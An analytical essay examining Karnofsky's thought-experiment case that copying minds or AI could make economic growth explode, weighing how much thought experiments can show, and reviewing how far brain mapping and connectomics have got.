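# Thought Experiments and Evidence in Forecasts about Copying Minds

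## What does the argument from copying minds claim?

The argument from copying minds is a conditional forecast about the long-run future. If people could copy human minds, or build equally capable artificial minds and copy those, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the argument in a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes. He began with a fictional machine, the Duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, which makes an identical copy of a boy who steps into it. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) asked how such a machine would affect the economy.

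Karnofsky stipulates that anyone can use the machine to make a copy quickly. The copy is an adult who starts in the same condition and state of mind as the original, with the same memories and skills, whereas an ordinary clone shares the original's DNA but has to grow up from a baby. The user can also choose an earlier state, such as Karnofsky as he was on 1 January 2015. The copies function normally, unlike the evil, soulless or decaying duplicates of science fiction. A user can make any number of them, but each has a noticeable cost. Karnofsky gives no figure for that cost except in a worked example with invented numbers.

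Karnofsky observes that much of today's economy works around a shortage of people whom nobody else can replace. Copies of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and some could take up physics or computer science. All this would raise output, but Karnofsky's argument for growth that keeps speeding up depends on a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. In his account, this loop drove the long acceleration of economic history until the demographic transition broke it. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, and growth settled to a steady pace.

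The Duplicator would restore the loop, because a society could turn spare output into more adults almost at once. Over the past century or so, the world economy has doubled every few decades. With a Duplicator, Karnofsky writes, it could double every year or every month until it reached the limits of matter and energy. He leaves open whether this would be good for people. It might end scarcity, or it might start a race in which people make as many copies of themselves as they can to try to take over the population.

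### From the machine to software

The Duplicator is a simple stand-in for two technologies that Karnofsky takes seriously, digital people and advanced AI. A week later, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) replaced the machine with a computer. Karnofsky uses "digital person" to mean a person, or a mind descended from people, that runs on a computer. He mainly considers a program modelled on a particular human being, which lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger, weather or emails just as that human being would.

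Anyone who can copy software could copy a digital person. A computer could also run a digital person much faster than a biological brain (Karnofsky suggests perhaps thousands or millions of times faster), run them more slowly to save money, or return them to an earlier state. Someone with a hard problem might make hundreds of temporary copies, let each try a different approach, and then copy the one that did best. Much of this comes from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded brains. Karnofsky credits the book, though he doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with Hanson's.

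He also draws conclusions beyond economics. Digital people could make social science more reliable by running clean experiments on their own copies. Whoever controlled a virtual environment would have almost unlimited power over its inhabitants. The population could spread through the galaxy, and a government of digital people could make itself nearly permanent.

The other technology is PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", a name Karnofsky coined in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. It means an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems could copy themselves and drive the Duplicator's loop with more AI instead of more people. Karnofsky explained that the loop did not apply to the AI of 2021 because innovation still depended on humans; those systems could not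 do everything it takes to have new ideas and to get themselves copied more efficiently.

The posts discuss the Duplicator first, then digital people, then AI, but Karnofsky expects events to come in a different order. In the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, he writes that neuroscience seems nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to copy it. He thinks digital people could arrive within a few decades mainly because advanced AI might come first and speed up the research. On his account, anyone who doubts the AI forecast therefore has little reason to expect digital people soon.

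### Emulation, simulation and the connectome

Karnofsky's main route to a digital person is mind uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it. The resulting program, called a whole brain emulation, reproduces the brain's causal workings in enough detail to do what that brain would do. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator imitates the low-level functions of another program or machine. They distinguished emulation, which reproduces all the relevant features of a system, from simulation, which reproduces some and simplifies or omits others.

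A footnote of theirs makes the difference exact. Describe a system by its state *x* at time *t*, by a rule *f* that turns the present state and the inputs *I* into the next state, and by a rule *g* that reads the outputs *O* off the state:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* under a one-to-one matching of the two systems' states. This strict definition is too demanding for brains, which are probably chaotic, meaning that a tiny initial difference grows until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a softer standard, under which an emulation may diverge from the original as long as it stays within the range of what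 the original might have done under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) shows why the distinction matters with the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. The model may have high behavioural fidelity, meaning that its outward behaviour closely matches the writer's, at least on topics the diary covers. It has no biological fidelity, which would require its inner workings to match those of the writer's brain.

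Karnofsky speaks loosely of "simulations" of people and defines a digital person by behaviour. His example is the American football player Jerry Rice as a character in a 1997 video game. Karnofsky says that if the designers kept improving the character until it gave interviews, joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes exactly as Rice would, it would have a mind that works just like Rice's. On the stricter definitions that does not follow, since two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. Perhaps nothing could match a person in every situation without sharing much of that person's inner organisation. That is a plausible guess about how such programs would have to work, but the definition cannot settle it.

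Emulating a brain starts with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete connectomes, detailed enough to show individual synapses, only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Even a complete connectome is much less than an emulation. It records which neurons connect, but electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron acts on another.

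### The six steps

Getting from a human brain to an economy that doubles every month requires several separate assumptions. Karnofsky does not number them, and the division into six below is this report's own.

1. Measurement: researchers can measure enough of a particular brain to build a copy from the results.
2. Fidelity: a program built from those measurements works as the brain does.
3. Consciousness: the running program has experiences, as the original person has.
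4. Identity: the program is the same person as the original.
5. Cheap copies: copies cost little to make and to run.
6. Growth: more copies make economic growth accelerate, so that each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before.

The first four are close to levels on a scale of success that Sandberg and Bostrom drew up. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database of the brain. The next are emulations that reproduce basic brain activity, then the full range of behaviour typical of the species, then the character of one individual. The top of the scale has three achievements that they did not try to rank against each other: an emulation that can fill a social role such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that continues the original person's existence. They left all three out of their technical analysis because they considered them poorly understood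 and hard to test. But they noted that an emulation that can fill a social role, and everything lower on the scale, seem to need no strong metaphysical assumptions.

The economic forecast about digital people requires measurement, fidelity, cheap copies and growth, but not consciousness or identity. Karnofsky writes in the FAQ on Cold Takes that digital copies could be enormously productive even if they were not conscious, and that his conclusions about productivity and social science would hardly change. The forecast also requires only behavioural fidelity, which is the less demanding kind. Karnofsky guesses that a program merely reproducing the brain's responses to its inputs would be conscious, but he allows that it might not be, and holds that it would do the economic work either way.

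Claims about the copies' welfare depend on consciousness, because a galaxy full of digital people could be wonderful or terrible for them only if they feel something. Easy copying and growth then determine how many lives are at stake. Karnofsky concedes that the overall stakes would be lower without consciousness, but he still expects the digital population, through its numbers and productivity, to determine what life is like for biological humans.

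A claim that someone would survive as software requires the software to be the same person. A dying man who hopes to live on this way gains nothing from a program that is productive, or even conscious, if it is somebody else. Karnofsky says of whether a digital copy of a person would be that person, "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much", which is a defensible answer when forecasting how the world would change.

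With advanced AI, the argument no longer requires measurement or fidelity, because nobody has to scan a brain to train an AI system and the system need not resemble any particular person. It instead requires that the AI be able to do more or less all of the work that drives research. In a Cold Takes post about this weak point, Karnofsky grants that only extreme automation would produce the consequences he foresees, because a few tasks left to humans could hold up everything else. He also grants that he has not spelled out how to automate every activity, including running experiments and waiting for them to finish. He responds that only a fairly small part of the economy would have to be automated to that extent. The argument still requires cheap copies and growth, as it did for digital people.

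### What Karnofsky stipulates, argues and supports with data

The steps differ a great deal in the kind of backing they receive.

| Step | For the Duplicator, Karnofsky | For digital people, he | For advanced AI, he |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | stipulates it | argues that neuroscience will get there | does not need it |
| Fidelity | stipulates it | argues for it along with measurement | needs AI that can do research instead |
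| Consciousness | stipulates it | assumes it in the main essay and argues for it in the FAQ | does not need it for growth |
| Identity | leaves it open | leaves it open | does not need it |
| Cheap copies | stipulates them, with no realistic price | argues from how software works and from an estimate of computing power | argues from how software works |
| Growth | argues from economic models and cites historical data | relies on the same models and data | relies on the same models and data |

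He argues only briefly that a brain could be measured and copied faithfully. He says uploading needs neuroscience that can observe and describe the key details of what a brain does, software that reproduces them, a computer to run it, and a passable virtual body and surroundings. He expects the neuroscience to be the hard part and says it may take a very long time, but he would bet on success. This is a prediction about future research, and he offers no measurements to support it.

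His estimate of what a copy would cost varies widely. He cites a report whose best guess is that matching the brain's input-output behaviour takes 10^15 operations per second, about ten times what a $10,000 computer could manage in 2021. At the report's high-end estimate of 10^22, he reckons the hardware would have cost about a trillion dollars. Copies might well flood the labour market at the lower price, but there would be hardly any at the higher one. Digital people would also have to keep adding computers for their population to keep growing. In a footnote to Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he suggests they could design better chips and solar panels and direct robots to do the mining and manufacturing. He presents his view of what makes computers expensive as his own impression.

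The argument uses historical data only in its step about economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that growth had tended to speed up as the economy got bigger. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged it "plausible but far from certain" that world output would be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, and Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting his report.

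Growth of 30% a year doubles an economy in a little over two and a half years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Davidson's conclusion covers any growth above 30%, so it doesn't specifically support a doubling every year, let alone every month. Karnofsky offers these two rates as speeds the economy could pass through on its way to its physical limits, and he doesn't derive either from a model fitted to data.

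## What can a thought experiment show, and when is more evidence needed?

A thought experiment is an imagined case from which someone draws a conclusion without carrying the case out. The Duplicator is one, and physicists and philosophers have used many others. Some have led people to true conclusions about nature, which is odd because imagining a case involves no new observations. Others seemed just as convincing but led people to false conclusions.

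### Stevin's chain and Lucretius's spear

The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a chain to work out how much force it takes to hold a weight on a slope. He published his answer in 1586, according to the Victorian historian of science William Whewell. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach retraced the argument in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883).

Stevin imagined a frictionless triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other. He hung a closed loop of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls over it, so that some lay on the two slopes and the rest hung underneath. If the loop started to slide, each ball would move into the place of the one ahead, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so whatever set the loop moving would keep it moving forever. Stevin thought perpetual motion absurd, so he concluded that the loop must stay still. The part underneath hangs symmetrically and pulls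 equally on both ends, so he could remove it without upsetting the balance. The balls on the long slope must therefore balance those on the short one, although they weigh twice as much.

In general, a weight *Q* on one slope balances a weight *P* on another slope of the same height when

*Q* / *P* = (length of *Q*'s slope) / (length of *P*'s slope)

If *P*'s slope is vertical, *P* hangs from the top, and the formula gives the pull needed to hold *Q*. On a slope ten metres long and two metres high, a hanging weight of 1 kg holds 5 kg in place.

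Stevin reached the correct rule without weighing anything, but he did draw on experience. Mach thought that Stevin rejected perpetual motion because nobody had ever seen a chain creep round a block by itself. Whewell suggested that the belief came instead from the idea that a chain's weight pulls it towards a resting position, and that nothing moves it further once it is there. On either account, Stevin began with a fact about how heavy things behave. If chains did creep round blocks by themselves, his reasoning would have produced a false rule.

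The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) is the Roman poet Lucretius's argument that space is infinite. Suppose space has an edge and someone throws a spear at it. If the spear flies through, that was not the edge. If it bounces back, something on the far side stopped it, and that something takes up space too. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and so goes on for ever.

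The last step fails because space could be finite and still have no edge. A circle has a finite length and no ends, and the surface of a globe has a finite area and no edge. Mathematicians have since learned to describe three-dimensional spaces of the same kind, though whether real space is like that is a question for astronomers. Lucretius assumed that space must either have an edge or be infinite. Nobody in his day knew how to describe another option, and he could not have found the mistake by picturing the spear more vividly.

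### Where the knowledge comes from

The philosopher of science John Norton explains both results in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* by arguing that thinking can only transform what people already know. In his view, a thought experiment is therefore an argument, and it deserves as much belief as that argument does once its premises are written out. Norton (2004) calls it "merely picturesque argumentation" in *On Thought Experiments*. Stevin reasoned well from a true premise, but Lucretius drew a conclusion that did not follow. Lucretius also relied on an unstated premise, which Norton identifies, that every boundary in space that has ever stopped people already had something on the other side.

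Norton's best evidence is that thought experiments come in contradictory pairs. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor. Its lift equals *mv*, where *m* is the mass of air the rotor pushes down each second and *v* is the speed of that air. If the rotor's radius doubles, it sweeps four times the area. If it also turns half as fast, it moves twice the original mass of air at half the speed, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, the same as before. Repeating these changes without end gives an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still holds the helicopter up. The other thought experiment in the pair starts with an ordinary rotor at rest. It gives no lift, and neither does a larger one at rest, so an infinitely large rotor at rest gives none.

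Both lines of reasoning are sound for every finite rotor and conflict only for the infinite one. Norton leaves his readers to work out what went wrong. The error is most likely the assumption that whatever holds at each finite stage also holds at the limit. This is some reason for caution about forecasts of rapid growth, which also extend a rule far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

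James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that Norton's account leaves out the most remarkable cases. His favourite is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones. If a musket ball is tied to a cannon ball, the pair is heavier than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. Aristotle's theory therefore contradicts itself, and the contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed. Brown points out that Galileo used no new data. He adds that the result is not a truth of logic, because bodies could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour without the same contradiction, since tying two red things together does not make anything redder. He concludes that Galileo grasped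 a law of nature directly, through a kind of intellectual perception that can err just as eyesight can.

Galileo's argument does not apply to colour, because joining two bodies adds their weights but not their colours. Brown invites readers to try the argument on a "fifth force" that some physicists once proposed, which would make different substances fall at slightly different rates. The argument seems to fail there too, and only an experiment could rule such a force out. This suggests, as Norton argues, that Galileo's reasoning depends on a premise about what makes things fall. Norton also objects that nobody can tell when this intellectual perception has worked. People know that they see badly in dim light or with one eye covered, but they have no comparable signs that they are misperceiving a law. Brown accepts that the burden of proof is his. Even if his account is right, it covers only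 a very small class of thought experiments, according to Häggqvist (2007) in *The A Priori Thesis*.

Mach's explanation is closer to Norton's, but it does more to show when a thought experiment is worth trusting. He believed that people store up a great deal of experience they have never put into words, and that an imagined case lets them consult it. This "instinctive knowledge" makes people much better at recognising what cannot happen than at saying what must. It is also fallible. Mach expected many of his readers to remember their shock on first hearing that a compass needle swings to one side when a current runs through a wire held parallel above it, since the arrangement's symmetry seems to give no reason for the needle to swing one way rather than the other. He concluded that instinctive knowledge is valuable only in areas that people know very well.

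People know a great deal about chains, but nobody has ever lived alongside copied adults. The Duplicator argument is therefore strongest where it relies on experience of related things, such as hiring, training and research. Few would doubt that a company with ten copies of its best engineer would find work for them, but it is less certain how an economy would behave with a billion copies.

### Wilkes's objections and the replies

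The British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes made the best-known attack on far-fetched thought experiments in *Real People* (1988). She criticised stories about personal identity, such as those in which people split like amoebas. She thought a thought experiment should meet the standards of a real one, in which the experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else steady. The stories she criticised leave out what else has changed. *Reconsidering a transplant* (Beck 2016) quotes her questions about a world where people split: "Does it have such institutions as marriage? How could that work? Or universities?" She also asked how often people split and whether they could predict or prevent it. When a story leaves such things open, each reader fills them in differently, and nobody can tell whether a reader is responding to the splitting or to the details they added.

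Wilkes also denied that being able to conceive of something makes it possible. Anyone can picture an iron bar floating on water, because the picture leaves out density. But an object floats only if it is less dense than water, and iron is more than seven times as dense. Philosophers still argue over how good a guide to possibility conceivability is, and some defend a close link between the two. In engineering, at least, the example is a good reason for caution. A cartoonist can draw a boy walking into a box and coming out as two boys without working out how the machine reads a brain.

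Together, Wilkes's objections form a dilemma. If the imagined event takes place in the world as it is, the laws of biology rule it out. If it takes place in some other world, nobody knows enough about that world to say what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that she goes too far, and it gives a good counterexample. Physicists can ask whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The case breaks a law of nature, but it is coherent, and people learn from it. One might add that it works because physicists can change one term in an equation and calculate the rest, whereas there is no equation for answering Wilkes's questions about universities.

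Simon Beck replies that Wilkes asks the wrong question, because a story about splitting is meant to test the concept of a person that its readers have now. They can apply that concept to a single, simple case without knowing how people in that world run their universities. He adds that thought experiments can refute a theory but can hardly confirm one. If a theory says that a person must keep the same body, one case in which readers agree that the person has survived in a different body counts against it. A story that fits a theory gives it hardly any support, because it also fits every rival theory that allows the same outcome.

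This is a reasonable defence of philosophers who study concepts, but it does not help a forecaster. Karnofsky is asking what would happen in a world with copies, not whether readers would call a copy a person, so he has to answer Wilkes's questions about that world's institutions. Would a copy own its wages? Who would house it? Could the original order it about? Economic growth might depend on the answers. Beck himself concedes that nobody has an adequate way to work out how people's practices would change in radically different circumstances.

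Muñoz-Corcuera (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity*, finds Beck's reply to Wilkes too quick. Even a refutation needs a stable background, because an unmentioned change elsewhere in the story could drive the reader's judgement. Muñoz-Corcuera's own defence relies on the idea that people carry out thought experiments by building mental models. To decide whether four elephants would fit in a neighbour's living room, someone pictures the room, takes out the furniture, puts in the elephants and looks, without going through an argument. But she has to remember roughly how big the room and the elephants are, and her answer will be unreliable if she remembers wrongly.

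On this view, a thought experiment is better the more closely the imagined situation resembles the real one in the respects that matter. A Martian that splits like an amoeba is a poor case, since readers know nothing about Martians. Muñoz-Corcuera prefers a story by the philosopher Marya Schechtman, in which a toxin destroys one organ after another and surgeons learn to replace each with a clone, until they are moving the cerebrum into a whole new body. The people in the story still have jobs, families and hobbies, so readers can apply what they know. The Duplicator is a mixed case by this standard, because Karnofsky describes the copies carefully but leaves open most of what an economist would want to know about the society around them.

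Wagner (2022) defends Wilkes's side in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*. He accepts imagined cases that keep to the facts about real people, but rejects those that remove such facts, as stories of teletransportation do. He argues that the concept of a person developed in a world where nobody splits or teleports, so judgements about a world where people do cannot be applied to this one. Forecasters face much the same problem in reverse when they apply regularities from the real economy to an imagined one. Economists learned what an extra worker contributes in a world where raising one takes about twenty years, and they cannot simply assume that the same relation would hold if it took an afternoon.

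### A forecast that worked

Forecasts from imagined cases can still have value. In October 1945, the British writer Arthur C. Clarke published a proposal in *Wireless World* for relaying television by satellite. He asked readers to imagine a station that circled the Earth above the equator exactly once a day, so that it would appear motionless from the ground. It could pass signals between any two points on the hemisphere below, and three such stations would cover the globe.

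The height of the orbit follows from Newton's law of gravitation. For a satellite on a circle of radius *r* that takes a time *T* to go round, gravity has to supply exactly the pull that circular motion requires:

*GM* / *r*² = 4π²*r* / *T*²,  so  *r*³ = *GMT*² / 4π²

Here *M* is the mass of the Earth and *G* is the gravitational constant. We don't need either value to get the answer, because the same equation applies to the Moon, which orbits the Earth every 27.3 days at a distance of about 384,000 km. Since *r* grows as the two-thirds power of *T*, an orbit that takes one day must be smaller by a factor of 27.3 to the power 2/3, or about 9.1. That makes its radius about 42,000 km, the figure Clarke gave. Astronomers had been testing the law on planets and moons for more than two centuries, so nobody had to launch anything to find out whether such an orbit existed.

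The remaining problems were mainly engineering, and Clarke estimated what many of the solutions would require. The rockets would have to be only twice as fast as some already being designed. A transmitter of about 1.2 kW could serve half the world, whereas London's television service had needed about 3 kW to reach less than fifty miles. Clarke acknowledged that nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could pass between the ground and outer space through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. He proposed testing this by sending instruments up on captured German V2 rockets or listening for radio echoes from the Moon. He later wrote in *American Heritage* that his idea was first realised in December 1958, when President Eisenhower made a broadcast by satellite. Satellites in the 24-hour orbit followed in the 1960s.

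The same proposal contains forecasts that went wrong. Clarke pictured crews living on his relay stations. He thought atomic-powered rockets able to reach the remoter planets would probably arrive in less than twenty years, but in 1965 rockets still burned chemical fuel to leave the ground, as they do now. He described the rockets as confidently as the orbit, but he could calculate the orbit from a law that others had tested repeatedly, while for the rockets he had only a general sense of where technology was heading. Clarke is also a favorable example, since few people remember the space forecasts of the 1940s that came to nothing.

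The Duplicator argument has no equivalent of Newton's law, and the closest substitute, Roodman's growth model, has not fitted the decades since 1990. Clarke's readers could accept the orbit because it followed from Newton's law, and argue about the rockets. Karnofsky's readers have to ask whether the growth model holds as well as whether anyone could build the Duplicator.

### What counts as evidence

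An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

Multiplying the current odds on a claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

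Clarke's Moon echo can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose an engineer in 1945 gives odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) that radio waves can cross the ionosphere. If they can, her equipment has an 80% chance of picking up an echo from the Moon. If they can't, she still has a 1% chance of mistaking stray noise for one. Hearing an echo has a likelihood ratio of 80 and raises her odds to 320 to 1. Hearing nothing has a ratio of 20% to 99%, or about 0.2, and lowers her probability from 80% to about 45%. Hearing nothing is much weaker evidence than hearing an echo because the equipment might simply have missed it. US Army engineers did detect an echo in January 1946.

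Being able to imagine the Duplicator story is no evidence for or against the growth forecast, because anyone can imagine copies of scientists making the economy boom, whether or not they really would. A thought experiment can still give someone a good reason to change her mind, because people do not notice everything that follows from what they believe. A reader may already accept that ideas raise output and that more people have more ideas. From the story, she can see that she should then expect a society that can copy people to grow faster. But this support for the forecast is only as strong as her reasons for those two beliefs, and she needs data to strengthen them.

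### A test for handwaving

People often complain that forecasts like this one are "handwaving", and often they are only expressing distaste. To make the complaint usable, we can say that a forecast is handwaving to the extent that it lacks a mechanism (an account of how one thing brings about the next), a magnitude and an explanation of where it comes from, or any observation that would count against it.

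Karnofsky writes that, with a Duplicator, the world economy "could double in size every year or month". The mechanism behind this claim is the feedback loop between people and ideas, which economists had studied long before he wrote.

The sentence is weaker on magnitude. It gives two doubling times that differ by a factor of twelve, with no derivation for either. Karnofsky's worked example is a toy economy in which 100 people produce 100 units of goods, a copy costs 10 units, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. If these people spent everything they produced on copies, there would be 110 of them the next year, each producing 1.05 units, and output would have grown by 15.5%. If a copy cost 100 units instead, output would grow by 6%, hardly more than the 5% from new ideas alone. The example shows that growth can speed up, but not how fast a real economy would grow, because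 the answer depends heavily on a price that Karnofsky made up.

It is even harder to say what evidence would count against the claim. Nobody can observe an economy with a Duplicator, and Karnofsky claims only that copying "could" speed up growth, which might be true even if copying arrived and growth stayed slow. The mechanism is easier to test. If economists found that adding researchers brought fewer and fewer new ideas, or that output depended mainly on something copies could not supply, such as land or energy, then confidence in the feedback loop should fall. Karnofsky therefore gives a reason for the direction of the effect, but he is largely handwaving about its speed.

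A claim can pass the test and still be false. Clarke set a deadline for atomic rockets and predicted that their exhaust would be about a thousand times faster. He was wrong, and because his prediction was specific, anyone could see that by 1965.

### Thought experiments where there are no data

Thought experiments let forecasters set out their assumptions about copied minds where others can examine them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem is usually read as wanting thought experiments banned from science because they are no substitute for real ones. A ban would be a poor rule for questions on which nobody can yet run a real experiment, because forecasters would keep making assumptions without setting them out.

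A thought experiment can show that two beliefs conflict before any measurement exists to settle which is wrong. At sixteen, Einstein wondered what he would see if he caught up with a beam of light. The ordinary rules of motion imply that the wave would appear to stand still beside him. But according to Maxwell's theory, a light wave exists only because its electric and magnetic fields keep changing, so a stationary one is impossible. The thought experiment showed that he could not keep both beliefs, though not which one to give up.

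Setting out an argument in full also reveals where people have relied on experience without noticing. In an example from Mach, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli thought he could prove the rule for combining two forces by geometry alone. He began with two equal forces pulling at right angles, and reasoned that by symmetry their combined effect must lie along the line midway between them. Mach replied that symmetry settles the line but not the direction along it. People know from having pulled things that an object pulled north and east moves north-east and not south-west. Mach still saw value in such attempts, because they show how little experience is enough to support a principle, as long as nobody forgets that the principle depends on it.

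The philosopher Marco Buzzoni goes further, and holds that without thought experiments scientists would not know what questions to put to nature. That may not be true of all scientists, but it fits Clarke, who had to imagine his relay station in some detail before he could see that he needed measurements of the ionosphere. The Duplicator can be useful in the same way. Without the machine, each of Karnofsky's stipulations becomes a question that somebody could investigate. The "noticeable cost" becomes a question about the price of computing, and the supply of new ideas becomes a question about what additional researchers achieve. The most demanding stipulation is that a copy has all the original's memories and skills, because anyone who wanted to make such a copy would first have to find out which features of a brain store them, and then measure those features.

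## How much of a brain can be measured today?

Neuroscientists have traced almost every neuron in the central nervous system of a fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain they have imaged in similar detail is about a millionth of the whole, and they have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Even the fly maps lack information that a copy might need, and nobody knows how much of it matters.

### From a living brain to a model

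Researchers have to record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, before they map its wiring, because mapping destroys the brain. Electrodes can time a neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, to the millisecond, but they pick up a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging can record many more. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when they are active, then film the glow through a microscope, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. They can also make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on and watch how the others respond. This shows which neurons affect which, whereas filming alone shows only which ones tend to be active together.

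The next stage is slicing, imaging and tracing the brain to produce a connectome. Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, so people have to proofread the results. Schons, a physician who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Mouse neurons are much bigger and have more branches.

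Finally, researchers have to work out what each connection does. They build a model with the animal's wiring and adjust its unknown values, such as the strength of each synapse, until the model's activity matches recordings of the animal's brain. If nobody recorded the animal while it was alive, they have to infer those values from the anatomy, and many sets of values may fit the same anatomy.

### What a connectome leaves out

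A simple model of a neuron shows which numbers are missing. The voltage *v*ᵢ of neuron *i* drifts back towards its resting level over a characteristic time τᵢ, while signals *r*ⱼ from other neurons push it up or down:

τᵢ d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = −*v*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, which is positive if *j* excites *i* and negative if *j* inhibits *i*. A connectome shows which of these strengths are zero and how many synapses each remaining connection has. It does not show how much a single synapse changes the voltage, or give τᵢ, which depends on the cell's membrane and its channels. In flies, software can predict from the images which chemical most neurons release, and this usually indicates whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Some modellers have then assumed that all synapses are equally strong.

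The equation is also incomplete. Connection strengths change as an animal learns, so a copy that could keep learning would need the rules for those changes. A map made at one moment does not contain them. Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses and alter the behaviour of cells that the neurons never touch. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but its genome encodes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides.

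The best evidence that these omissions matter comes from the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues, who used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, draws a broader conclusion. He argues that the worm's wiring diagram alone must contain too little information to emulate its brain, because scientists have had the diagram for decades and still cannot do it. This failure is weaker evidence than Randi's experiment because it has other possible causes. For most of that time, researchers could not record from many of the worm's neurons at once, and no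 single laboratory had all the skills required. But Randi's measurements also support Deng's conclusion, and he sensibly proposes adding the chemical make-up of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

### What neuroscientists have mapped so far

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several times | about half of them |
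| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | whole brain, proofreading unfinished | more than 70,000, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain, and whole brain with nerve cord | roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | tiny samples from patients |

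The first connectome, of the worm C. elegans, was published in 1986 and took 15 years. White and colleagues traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and combined parts of several worms into one map. Later researchers found that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the map describes a typical worm and may not exactly match any actual one.

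Scientists have mapped the fruit fly brain twice. The first map, of a female brain, appeared in October 2024 and contains 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to FlyWire, the project that produced it. Proofreading took about 33 person-years. In September 2026, a second consortium published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date, with 166,700 neurons. Because the neck, which connects the brain to the nerve cord, is intact, researchers can trace a signal's path from the eyes to the legs of a single animal.

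*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes running seven electron microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 mm³ of tissue and spending an estimated 44 person-years on proofreading. "Complete" here means that the team is confident it found essentially every neuron it could trace. The connections are much less complete. About a fifth of the synaptic sites the software detected were errors, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Only 40.1 percent of the detected synaptic connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. In the rest, at least one end lies on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron.

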